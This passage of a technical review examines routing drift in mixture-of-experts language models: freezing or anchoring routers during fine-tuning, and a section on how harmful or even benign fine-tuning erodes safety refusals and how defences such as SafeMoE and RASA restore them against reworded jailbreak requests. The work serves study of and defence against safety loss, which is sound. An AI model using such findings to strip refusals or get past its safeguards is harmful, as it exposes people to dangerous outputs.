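*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) measured changes in weights instead. It used two stages of reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that also processes audio, to reason about sounds. In the first stage, the router matrices changed by about 0.03% of their size in the first layer and 0.18% near the end of the network. The experts changed by about 0.11% in the first layer and 0.06% near the end. The second stage had a similar pattern. *Audio-DeepThinker* concludes that the model learned to reason mainly by reorganising its routing rather than by rewriting the knowledge stored in its experts.

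The weights alone don't support that conclusion. In the first layer, the experts changed more than the router did. The hidden states also changed much more than the router matrices, with a cosine distance of 0.025 to 0.061 in most layers, equivalent to rotating each vector by 13 to 20 degrees. Unless most of that change lies in directions that don't affect the routers' outputs, it probably affects expert selection more than the tiny change in router weights. The study also started from an instruct model, so its figures don't include any drift from earlier post-training.

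Researchers could measure total drift directly by using one software package to run the base model, the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning and the final model on the same saved answers. Comparing the three would show how much of the drift came from reinforcement learning and how much from the training before it.

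## Should post-training hold the router near its pretrained routing?

Holding the router near its pretrained routing helps some models much more than others. On Moonlight, a loose constraint of this kind raised maths accuracy by 16 points over plain fine-tuning. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same constraint made no clear difference after maths training and gave a slightly lower average score after code training.

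Developers have four main options. They can train the router freely with the rest of the model, add a load-balancing loss that pushes it towards even use of the experts, or freeze its weights. They can also anchor it by adding a constraint that favours the base model's routing while the router keeps training. None of these options guarantees that a token keeps reaching the same experts, because even a frozen router scores hidden states that change during training.

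### The early case for freezing

An early argument for freezing the router came from Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*. They found that MoE models tended to overfit fine-tuning datasets, which are small compared with pretraining data, and that this overfitting often made routing inconsistent. They therefore froze the router and the experts and trained only the rest of the model.

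Their model was a 12-layer text encoder, pretrained on 94 languages, with one MoE layer that sent each token to one of 32 experts. They fine-tuned it on English examples and tested it in many languages. Averaged over five runs, freezing the router and experts raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.2% on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and raised the F1 score from 63.9 to 64.3 on MLQA, a question-answering test. The gains are small, and because the experts were frozen too, they don't show that freezing the router was what helped.

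Chi and colleagues froze the router during fine-tuning but kept the load-balancing loss, and they report that keeping it helped. The loss can still train earlier layers to produce hidden states that score higher for less busy experts, because gradients pass through a frozen router. The router has one row per expert, and they show that the part of the gradient passing through it moves a hidden state along a weighted sum of those rows, which changes the experts' scores.

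### Current defaults

Much of today's training software tends to favor limiting changes to the router. NVIDIA's *Adapting Megatron Bridge in Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* advises developers to consider freezing the router and turning off load balancing to stabilize training. The documentation for ChatLearn, Alibaba's reinforcement learning framework, recommends weakening or disabling the load-balancing loss and slowing updates to the selection bias. For supervised fine-tuning, according to Qwen's documentation, the popular library Unsloth doesn't train the router of Qwen3's MoE models by default. But Keras' *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model* has a nonzero load-balancing coefficient by default (0.001).

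The main argument for freezing the router in reinforcement learning is that it stabilises training. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) compares freezing the router after a warm-up with adding noise to the routing. Both prevented collapse, but the model with the frozen router ended up less capable. Freezing also didn't stabilise training in the small model, with one expert per token, that Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained.

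### Freezing for part of the training

In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the point in training at which the router is frozen matters. For their benchmark, MoE-Bench, they fine-tuned OLMoE and a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for three epochs on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and responses. They split training into halves and froze the router, the experts or nothing in each half, giving nine schedules. The table shows average accuracy for six of these schedules on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

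| Frozen in first half | Frozen in second half | OLMoE (%) | DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 65.16 | 64.97 |
| Router | Router | 65.15 | 64.90 |
| Router | Nothing | 65.23 | 64.94 |
| Nothing | Router | 65.35 | 64.90 |
| Nothing | Experts | 64.73 | 64.90 |
| Experts | Experts | 65.08 | 64.29 |

Qiu and colleagues recommend training everything at first and then freezing the router. Of the nine schedules, this one had the highest accuracy on OLMoE, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.19 points and trailed it by 0.07 on the DeepSeek model. Without repeated runs, gaps this small could easily be noise. Freezing the experts throughout lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 0.68 points, so the expert part of Chi and colleagues' policy looks worse here than the router part.

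Qiu and colleagues conclude in their appendix that none of the schedules meaningfully changed how either model used its experts. OLMoE used its experts most evenly with the recommended schedule, but the difference was small: the entropy of its expert use was 5.70 bits, compared with 5.69 after ordinary fine-tuning. Perfectly even use of its 64 experts would give 6 bits. Qiu and colleagues also report that OLMoE gave its most truthful and least harmful answers with the recommended schedule.

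Lowering the router's learning rate is a compromise between training it freely and freezing it. On the DeepSeek model, halving the router's rate gave 65.06% and cutting it to a tenth gave 64.66%, again close to the 64.97% from ordinary fine-tuning. The OLMoE results for this test are unusable because the published scores at three reduced rates are identical to those for three freezing schedules on every benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

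LIMA is so small that the router may have had little to learn from it. Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and trained routers on the larger task datasets from the original ESFT study. They also tested their own method, *DenseMixer*, which gives the router a better training signal. Ordinary training doesn't run the experts the router rejects, so the router can't learn whether one of them would have done better. DenseMixer runs every expert on each token and uses the rejected experts' outputs to calculate the router's update, but the layer's output still comes only from the selected experts. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

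| Model | Router frozen | Ordinary training | DenseMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 32.79 | 35.44 | 38.35 |
| OLMoE with LoRA | 32.76 | 32.85 | 35.66 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 44.56 | 43.76 | 45.99 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE with LoRA | 39.19 | 39.15 | 42.01 |

Freezing the router lowered OLMoE's score by 2.65 points, with nearly all of the drop on two coding tests. On HumanEval, one of the two, the frozen version scored 7.2%, below the base model's 11.0%. Qwen1.5-MoE did slightly better with a frozen router. With LoRA, freezing the router made almost no difference to either model.

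One DenseMixer experiment gives a rough idea of the noise in these scores. It ran all the experts on OLMoE but kept the ordinary router update, and scored 0.68 points above ordinary training. If the extra experts' outputs went unused, the two methods are mathematically the same and the gap is due to chance. Qwen1.5-MoE's 0.80-point gain from freezing the router is about the same size.

DenseMixer beat both alternatives in every row, so freezing the router may sometimes look better only because the usual router updates are poor. However, DenseMixer's better signal raised the computation per layer by 46% and training time by about 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

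### How Router Prior Bias works

Lee and colleagues designed Router Prior Bias (RPB) to anchor the router without freezing it. Before fine-tuning, they run the base model once over the training set. For each example, they average the router's probabilities over the prompt and, separately, over the answer, because the two are routed differently. If *s* is one of these two spans and |*s*| its number of tokens, the average for expert *e* in a given layer is

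$$\pi_e = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} p_{\text{base}}(e \mid t)$$

They limit each average to between 0.05/*N* and 5/*N*, where *N* is the number of experts, so that no expert gets an extreme bias. For Moonlight, with 64 experts, the limits are about 0.0008 and 0.078. They then take the logarithm of the limited value *c<sub>e</sub>* and subtract the mean over all experts:

$$b_e = \ln c_e - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln c_i$$

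During fine-tuning, every token in the span has this bias added to its router scores before top-*k* selection:

$$z'_e = z_e + \beta\, b_e$$

The number *β* sets the strength of the bias and is 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose a layer has four experts, and the base model's average probabilities over an answer are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The biases are 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. Partway through fine-tuning, the router gives a token in that answer the scores 2.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −1.0. Without the biases, top-2 selection would pick experts 1 and 3. Adding the biases changes the scores to 2.59, 1.30, 1.10 and −1.79, so experts 1 and 2 process the token instead. If expert 3's original score had been 2.0, its biased score would have been 1.90, and the router would still have selected it.

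Lee and colleagues remove the bias after training, so the finished model relies on its own router.

### Simpler anchors

The simplest alternative is the penalty on router weight changes that helped separate the causes of Moonlight's drift. It requires storing only a copy of the original router matrices, whereas RPB requires stored averages for every training example. The penalty also treats all text alike, while RPB's bias depends on how the base model routed each example.

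Lee and colleagues tried two more anchors, each adding a term to the loss. One is the KL divergence from the base model's average probabilities for the span to the current router's probabilities for each token. The other is the squared difference between the current scores and the logarithms of the base averages, after centring both around zero. Both push all the tokens in an answer towards the same average, although the base model routed them differently.

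### Results on Moonlight

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code. The table gives average accuracy on three tests in the training subject and six in other subjects, over three training runs.

| Method | Maths training: maths tests | Maths training: other tests | Code training: coding tests | Code training: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.44 | 15.65 | 28.34 | 35.83 |
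| Load-balancing loss | 31.91 | 14.97 | 30.73 | 35.56 |
| Router Prior Bias | 45.77 | 19.53 | 41.37 | 38.70 |
| Weight penalty | 44.38 | 19.34 | 41.50 | 38.28 |

RPB beat plain fine-tuning by 16.3 points on the maths tests and 13.0 on the coding tests, and did better in other subjects too. The weight penalty did about as well, as did the other two anchors, whose averages over all nine tests were within about one point of RPB's. The form of the anchor therefore matters little.

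Load balancing did much worse than anchoring, but it beat plain fine-tuning by about 2.4 points in the training subject both times. Moonlight's pretraining balanced the experts mainly by adjusting a selection bias, so the load-balancing loss was closer to a new constraint than a resumed one, although Lee and colleagues describe it as re-applied.

Regularising the router doesn't help unless the constraint is defined relative to the base model. Lee and colleagues tested the z-loss, a common penalty on large router scores. For a token with scores *z<sub>i</sub>*, the penalty is the square of ln Σ*e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup>*. Moonlight scored lower with the z-loss than with plain fine-tuning, whether it was trained on maths or code.

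Anchoring left the final top-*k* overlap with the base model almost unchanged, so it is unclear how it raised accuracy so much. RPB could matter mainly during training, by determining which experts learn from each example. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that experts outside a token's original community receive less of the training signal, but they didn't measure this.

The weight penalty is harder to explain this way, since it never alters a selection directly. Raising its strength, *λ*, from 100 to 10,000 changed the average score by only 0.25 points after maths training and 1.0 after code training. At *λ* = 0 the method is plain fine-tuning, so most of the benefit must appear below 100, where Lee and colleagues didn't test. Recording the routing throughout runs in that range might show what the penalty prevents.

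### Other models and more data

The large advantage over plain fine-tuning disappeared when Lee and colleagues changed the model or the data. They repeated the experiment on the base model of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and trained Moonlight on about 94,000 examples from OpenR1-Math-220k, a separate mathematics collection. The table gives average accuracy across all nine tests.

| Model and training data | Plain | Load balancing | RPB | Weight penalty |
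|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 20,000 maths | 20.25 | 20.61 | 28.27 | 27.69 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 code | 33.34 | 33.95 | 39.59 | 39.35 |
| Moonlight, 94,000 maths | 40.44 | 31.20 | 41.40 | – |
| Qwen3, 20,000 maths | 56.96 | 54.94 | 57.58 | 57.39 |
| Qwen3, 20,000 code | 64.10 | 62.97 | 63.13 | 63.93 |

For Qwen3, the 0.62-point gain from RPB after maths training is smaller than the variation between runs. After code training, plain fine-tuning did best, 0.97 points ahead of RPB.

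On the larger maths collection, RPB's advantage on Moonlight shrank from 8.0 points to 1.0. Changing the data raised the score without anchoring by 20 points, far more than any anchor did. Anchoring may compensate for something that goes wrong when Moonlight trains on the smaller sets. The two maths collections differ in source as well as size, so the amount of data may not explain the difference. Training on random subsets of the larger collection would test whether it does.

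These three new comparisons gave stronger support to the case against load balancing. Fine-tuning with the load-balancing loss scored lowest in all three, though its deficit on Qwen3 was small and, for maths, uncertain. On the larger Moonlight collection, it scored 9.2 points below plain fine-tuning. Switching the loss off is therefore a safer default than leaving it on.

Lee and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with one training run per method. RPB beat plain fine-tuning on the same nine tests by 1.3 points after maths training and by 0.05 points after code training.

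### Shuffled priors and hard assignment

To find out why anchoring helped Moonlight, Lee and colleagues varied the content of the bias and how strictly it applied. In one control, they shuffled the experts' identities within each community of experts that often work together, so the bias still favoured the right communities but often the wrong experts within them. The shuffle replaced 46% of the experts that the averages ranked highest for maths and 60% of those ranked highest for code.

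In the hard version, the base model's averages alone determine which six experts process an answer during training. Every token in the answer goes to those six, whatever its own scores, but the router still sets their weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with the original averages, with averages shuffled within communities, and with averages shuffled across all the experts. The table gives the average score on nine tests and how similar the trained model's expert communities are to the base model's.

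| Moonlight training method | Maths score | Maths community NMI | Code score | Code community NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.25 | 0.575 | 33.34 | 0.588 |
| RPB | 28.27 | 0.631 | 39.59 | 0.629 |
| RPB, shuffled within communities | 27.23 | 0.632 | 38.96 | 0.632 |
| Hard assignment | 24.08 | 0.634 | 31.54 | 0.642 |
| Hard, shuffled within communities | 18.77 | 0.634 | 24.87 | 0.636 |
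| Hard, shuffled across all experts | 3.59 | 0.642 | 17.96 | 0.650 |

Hard assignment preserved the base model's communities at least as well as RPB but scored 4 to 8 points lower, and the worst model had the highest community similarity. Closeness to the base model's routing therefore can't explain why anchoring works, and training for closeness alone could badly damage a model.

One possible reason for the high similarity is that hard assignment fixes which experts run, so the router gets little training in selection. It may therefore stay close to the base router while the rest of the model learns to depend on the wrong experts. When Lee and colleagues then let the router select experts, its choices resembled the base router's but no longer suited the model.

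Shuffling the bias within communities lowered performance by only about a point, so Lee and colleagues conclude that favouring the right community is enough. But they didn't test a soft bias shuffled across all experts. If that also worked, the benefit would not depend on the base model's communities.

They also conclude that developers should hold routing softly, because strict enforcement is harmful. But hard assignment differs from RPB in two other ways, either of which could explain the lower scores. It stops the router from sending different tokens in an answer to different experts, and it applies only during training, so the finished model routes differently from how it was trained. Even so, after maths training, a single run with hard assignment and the original averages scored 39.9 on the maths tests, well above plain fine-tuning's 29.4, and lost ground mainly in other subjects.

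The hard controls are therefore poor evidence against freezing. A frozen router still scores every token separately, and it works the same way during and after training. Lee and colleagues present freezing as the strictest option but didn't test it. Training with a frozen router on the same data would show whether the router has to keep learning to get the benefit. Another useful control would record which experts the base model picks for each token and require the same choices during training, much as routing replay does in reinforcement learning. This would strictly enforce the base routing without sending a whole answer to the same experts.

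### Did the models lose abilities or stop answering in the right format?

Some of the Moonlight scores are so low that they probably don't measure knowledge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, random guessing gives 25%. The base model scored 26.4%, which fell to 13.7% after plain fine-tuning on maths and rose to 56.3% after plain fine-tuning on code. The base model could probably already answer many of the questions, but not in the form that the scoring program required, since code examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about law or history. Maths training probably made this problem with the form of the answers worse.

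RPB reduced the damage only slightly. After maths training with RPB, Moonlight scored 16.3% on MMLU, still below the base model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the base model scored 24.6%, plain fine-tuning 10.3% and RPB 11.5%. Guessing would score about 25% on either test, and the trained models scored well below that, so part of RPB's advantage in other subjects could come from answering in a readable format more often. Comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options would avoid this problem.

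Format is a less likely explanation for the maths gains, because the scoring program accepts the last number in a response if it finds no marked answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 26.2% to 19.5%, while RPB raised it to 41.9%. The base model's score varied by about 10 points between repeated tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But plain fine-tuning left the model no better at these problems than before, which makes it a weak baseline, and some of the 16-point gain may reflect how badly that run went.

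Lee and colleagues caution that anchoring may behave differently when the training data contains long chains of reasoning. They also cannot predict from a base model whether anchoring will help it. For now, a developer would have to compare short runs with and without an anchor on their own data.

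## Does routing drift weaken a fine-tuned model's refusals?

Routing drift probably causes some of the loss of refusals during fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much. Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to decline, even when the training examples are harmless. Researchers have linked some experts to refusal, so a model might stop refusing if its router no longer sends harmful requests to those experts. Researchers can test an expert's supposed role in refusal by measuring the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

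All the experiments start from an aligned model, one already post-trained to refuse. They measure drift from that model's routing, so they don't show whether experts still have the roles they had at the end of pretraining.

### Drift and harmful answers rise together

Kim and colleagues ran benign and harmful fine-tuning on the chat versions of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The benign runs used 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The harmful runs used 500 harmful examples mixed with 5,000 dialogues and their summaries.

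During training, they tested each model on harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They also tracked the routers' KL divergence from the aligned model at the last token of each request, which they call safety routing drift. The harmfulness score is the percentage of responses that another model classified as unsafe. The table gives the correlation between drift and harmfulness over each run.

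| Model | Benign examples | With 500 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Both measures rose in all six runs, and the harmful examples raised harmfulness much more than the benign ones did.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that climb steadily during training will correlate strongly. The reported p-values imply about 11 checkpoints per run. If one quantity grows in proportion to the number of steps and the other in proportion to its square root, their correlation over 11 evenly spaced checkpoints is 0.96. A better test would check whether, among models trained for equally long, those with more drift are also more harmful.

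The drift was also small, at most about 0.001 to 0.003 depending on the model. A divergence of 0.001 means that no more than about 2% of the router's probability moved between experts. But a shift that small is enough to change which experts run. For example, if the last selected expert and the first rejected one each have a probability of about 0.03 and their scores differ by 0.06, closing that gap takes a divergence of only about 0.00003. Kim and colleagues didn't report top-*k* overlap, so the number of experts that changed is unknown.

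### A penalty on routing drift

Kim and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, anchors the router as the methods in the previous section do, but only on harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, they run the aligned model on 100 such requests and save its router scores at the last token of each. They then fine-tune as usual, pausing at intervals for a few updates that reduce this penalty:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean}_{x,\ell}\; D_{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{aligned}}_{\ell}(x)/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_{\ell}(x)/\tau)\big)$$

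Here *z<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*x*) is the list of router scores in layer *ℓ* for request *x*. A temperature *τ* below 1 concentrates the penalty on the top-ranked experts. With the earlier scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the top expert's probability is 0.61 at *τ* = 1 and 0.84 at *τ* = 0.5.

By default, the penalty applies once per epoch. The runs lasted three epochs, or about 516 steps, so it applied only about three times. The penalty added about 2% to the training time.

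The table shows harmfulness after training on two tasks, each with 500 harmful examples mixed in. The task score measures how closely summaries match the reference in one task, and how often the model writes exactly the right database query in the other.

| Model and task | Harmfulness, aligned | Harmfulness, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmfulness, SafeMoE | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SafeMoE |
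|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE, queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

SafeMoE kept harmfulness close to the aligned model's in every case but one, and the task score never fell by more than a point. The protection was weakest for OLMoE on database queries, where 17% of responses were still unsafe.

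Kim and colleagues also trained five larger models, with 21 to 141 billion parameters, on 500 harmful examples alone. The models' harmfulness scores were initially between 1 and 7. Ordinary fine-tuning raised them to between 67 and 84, while with SafeMoE they were between 2 and 8.

### What else the penalty preserves

These results add to the evidence from the correlations, because penalizing drift should have left harmfulness high if drift were a by-product of training unrelated to refusal. But the penalty may have preserved refusals by keeping the hidden states close to the aligned model's, and the routing may have stayed in place only as a side effect.

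The training set-up makes this a serious possibility. In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only LoRA corrections to the attention layers and left the router and expert weights unchanged, so all the routing drift came from changed hidden states. The experts linked to refusal still produced the same output for any given input. The penalty could likewise act only by changing the hidden states.

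OLMoE's routing probabilities depend only on the differences between its 64 router scores, so matching the aligned model's probabilities exactly would fix the hidden state along up to 63 independent directions in each layer. If some of those directions encode that a request is harmful, the penalty preserves that information for later layers, which might then produce a refusal regardless of which experts had run.

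Some results suggest that the penalty does more than keep harmful requests with particular experts. Training on harmful examples lowered Mixtral-8x22B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 78.9% to 66.5%, but only to 78.4% with SafeMoE. A penalty calculated from 100 harmful requests therefore prevented nearly all of the loss on largely unrelated questions. In gpt-oss-20b, however, it prevented only about a quarter of a similar loss.

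Harmfulness can also fall substantially while drift remains. SafeDelta, a defence that limits which weight changes a fine-tuned model keeps, cut OLMoE's harmfulness from 62 to 13 after training on summaries. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDelta and the other rival defences failed to address the large drift in OLMoE's upper layers. If that drift were the main cause of the lost refusals, SafeDelta should have reduced harmfulness much less.

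The location of routing drift doesn't settle whether it weakens refusals. Penalising drift in only OLMoE's upper eight layers protected refusals about as well as penalising it in all 16. This fits a routing explanation, because drift was greatest in the upper layers. But the routers in those layers score hidden states that the lower layers helped to produce, so the penalty also constrains the lower layers.

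When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights, SafeMoE cut harmfulness from 58 to 2, even though the experts themselves could now change. They argue that this further supports the central role of routing. The result shows that the method works beyond LoRA, but the penalty still constrains the hidden states, and full fine-tuning lets it do so through more weights.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) attributes more of the refusal behaviour to signals that bypass the expert layers than to the experts. Routing differences between harmful and harmless requests reliably indicated what drives refusal in only one of the models it tested.

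### Restoring the original routes

Researchers can isolate the effect of routing by keeping the fine-tuned model's weights and making it use the aligned model's routes. Kim, Song and colleagues report such a test in *SafeMoE*, the slides for their 2026 conference presentation. They gave a fine-tuned model the initial model's routing weights at successive points in training, and its harmfulness fell. This is better evidence than the penalty provides, because the model's weights were the same with and without the restored routes.

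Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran a similar test on a model that had gained refusals instead of losing them. They trained all the weights of OLMoE's instruct version to refuse harmful requests that had been reworded to get past its refusals. They then recorded the original model's routes for three sets of these requests and made the trained model use those routes while reading each prompt, but let it use its own routing while writing the answer. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate model judged harmless.

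| Requests | Original model | After safety training | After training, with original routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 47 | 99 | 61 |
| Set 2 | 10 | 100 | 54 |
| Set 3 | 24 | 100 | 55 |

Restoring the original routes removed 51–73% of the gain from safety training. Liang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent improvement came from sending requests to different experts, and that the experts responsible for unsafe answers were not fully corrected. They found a similar drop of about 40 percentage points in Mixtral-8x7B.

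The 51–73% is a rough estimate of how much routing contributed. It could be too low, because the model routed freely while writing its answers, or too high, because the original routes may not suit the retrained weights and the mismatch itself could disrupt the refusals. Liang and colleagues didn't test other routes that differed from the trained model's by the same amount. But a mismatch that only made the answers incoherent should not have made so many of them harmful.

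A model can also learn to refuse without much change in routing. Liang and colleagues' method, RASA, trains selected experts with the routers frozen, then trains the routers to route reworded requests more like the originals. Restoring the original routes in that model lowered harmlessness by only 4 to 6 points, partly because its routing had changed less. The KL divergence from the original model's routing was 0.004 to 0.006, compared with 0.022 to 0.054 after full training.

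Another of their tests shows more directly that the experts' weights matter. When they restored the original weights of the experts RASA had trained, harmlessness fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts left it at 92%, but that is a weak control because RASA had never trained most of them.

SafeMoE did little against the reworded requests in Liang and colleagues' tests. With SafeMoE, OLMoE's harmlessness was 53%, 18% and 30% on the three sets, only 6 to 8 points above the original model's. This is as expected, because SafeMoE keeps routing close to the aligned model's, which can protect the refusals that model already has but should not add many new ones.

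### Which control would separate the explanations?

The route test needs a clear measure of how much harm different routing could undo. Wang, Gu and colleagues define one for merged models:

$$H(\pi;\pi') = \text{mean}\big[\,\text{loss}(\text{model with routing } \pi) - \text{loss}(\text{same model with routing } \pi')\,\big]$$

Here *π* is the model's current routing, *π′* is an alternative, and all the other weights stay the same. For refusals, the loss could be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for any other. If a fine-tuned model gave 62 unsafe responses to 100 requests with its own routing, and 40 with the aligned model's routing, *H* would be 0.22.

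Scrambling the router scores in OLMoE confirmed that replaying routes can detect damage. Replaying the undisturbed routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy on science questions when four of the 16 layers were scrambled, and 26.6 to 32.8 when all 16 were. But replaying the source models' routes in ordinary merged models gave no reliable gain in accuracy.

Even if replaying the aligned model's routes in the fine-tuned model clearly reduced unsafe responses, that wouldn't prove that routing drift had caused the loss of refusals. Wang, Gu and colleagues caution that routing can repair a loss that began elsewhere. The aligned model's routes depend on its hidden states, so they carry some information about how it interpreted the request. Replaying them could give the fine-tuned model information that its own hidden states had lost.

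A useful control would keep the expert weights the same and replay random routes that differ from the fine-tuned model's routes as much as the aligned model's routes do. Wang, Gu and colleagues used such matched random routes to compare layer outputs. If the random routes reduced unsafe responses as much as the aligned routes, the benefit would not depend on which experts the aligned model chose. Researchers should also count refusals, because a model that produces nonsense also gets a low harmfulness score.

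The penalty itself could be tested by running the SafeMoE model with the routes of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, the same control suggested earlier for RA-MoE. If the model still refused, preserved hidden states would explain SafeMoE's success better than preserved routing.

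## Do interpretations of experts made on the base model still hold?

An expert label is a short description of what an expert responds to or does. No published study appears to have labelled the same experts before and after post-training, so nobody knows how many labels stay accurate. Post-training could make a label wrong by sending the expert different tokens, by changing what the expert computes, or by training another expert to do the same job. Studies of routing drift have not tested labels, but some of their findings suggest that labels will stay accurate and others suggest that they won't.

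### How Herbst and colleagues label experts

To label an expert, Herbst and colleagues look for text on which it changes the hidden state most. The router's weight alone is a poor guide, since a selected expert may output almost nothing. They therefore multiply the weight by the size of the output, and score each snippet of text *s* by its highest-scoring token:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

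Here *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the router's weight for expert *i*, and the double bars denote the length of that expert's output vector. An expert with weight 0.6 and output length 1 scores 0.6 on a token, while one with weight 0.2 and output length 10 scores 2.0.

Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token snippet from each document in the Pile, a large text collection, until they had two million tokens. They kept the 40 top-scoring snippets for each expert. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of those snippets and the next tokens the expert promoted most strongly, and it wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. They found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into next-token scores.

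They then tested each label on 20 other snippets, 10 from the expert's top 40 and 10 on which other experts in the layer were active. Gemini classified each snippet as fitting the label or not. The F1 score combines precision, the share of snippets classified as fitting that belonged to the expert, with recall, the share of the expert's snippets classified as fitting. The labels cover eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many of Qwen3's scored above 0.9.

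Several of the worst labels were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes verbs after words such as "to" and "will". A few of its top snippets contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", so Gemini described it as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. When scoring, Gemini rejected snippets with ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". It accepted one of the expert's ten snippets and no others, so precision was perfect but the F1 score was only 0.18.

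### The trigger–target test

A good F1 score shows that a label fits the text, but not that the expert affects the model's output as the label implies. Herbst and colleagues tested for that effect in 30 OLMoE experts, ten from each of layers 4, 9 and 14. Gemini wrote 20 short test cases from each label, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case has a trigger word that should be routed to the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room".

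They then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly added to the target's score and ranked the experts by that amount. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of the test cases written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so a randomly chosen expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time, and the 80% figure is no better than chance. An unselected expert adds nothing to the target's score, so any selected expert that raises the score at all must rank in the top eight. The better evidence is that the router consistently sent the matched cases to the labelled expert, which would not happen by chance.

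The calculation also covers only an expert's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers. Herbst and colleagues did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

### Which checkpoints did they label?

Herbst and colleagues do not say whether they labelled experts in base or post-trained models, but the model names suggest an answer for two of them. The Allen Institute adds "Instruct" to the name of its post-trained OLMoE, so the "OLMoE-1B-7B" in their list is probably the base model. Qwen adds "Base" to the names of its base models, so "Qwen3-30B-A3B" is probably the post-trained version. ERNIE's name does not show which version they used.

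If that is right, the OLMoE labels may be out of date for the model people use, while the Qwen3 labels would already describe a post-trained model. The high scores of the Qwen3 labels would show that experts can still be labelled after post-training, but not that labels made on Qwen3's base model would have been the same.

### Three claims in one label

One of the best-scoring labels, with a perfect F1 score, belongs to expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer: "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers." LaTeX is a markup language for writing formulas, and its braces have to come in pairs.

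This interpretation combines three claims. The token claim is that the router sends symbols inside LaTeX formulas to expert 17. The output claim is that the expert's output raises the scores of closing braces. The effect claim is that the model would be worse at closing braces without the expert.

The evidence for these claims is uneven even in the original model. Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far each expert departs from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert 17 scored 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for those it promotes, so it receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens and is distinctive mainly in its output. The effect claim is untested because the trigger–target test did not include the last layer.

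The label for expert 60 in layer 9, which is about Asian and African names, rests on different evidence from expert 17's. Expert 60 scored 0.176 for the tokens it receives and 0.130 for those it promotes. It responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "uru", including the "uru" in the website name GuruFocus. A change in routing would probably damage this label more than expert 17's.

### What could happen to the LaTeX expert

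The table shows what would happen to each claim about expert 17 if post-training made only one kind of change.

| Change | Token claim | Output claim | Effect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula symbols go to other experts | Fails | Holds for any given hidden state | Fails |
| The expert's weights change | Holds | May fail | May fail |
| Another expert learns the same job | Holds | Holds | May fail |

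Suppose training updates only the last layer's router, and the router stops sending symbols in formulas to expert 17. The expert would still turn the same hidden state into the same output, so a researcher who tested it on hidden states saved from the base model would find no change. But it would no longer help to close formulas, because it would not run on their symbols.

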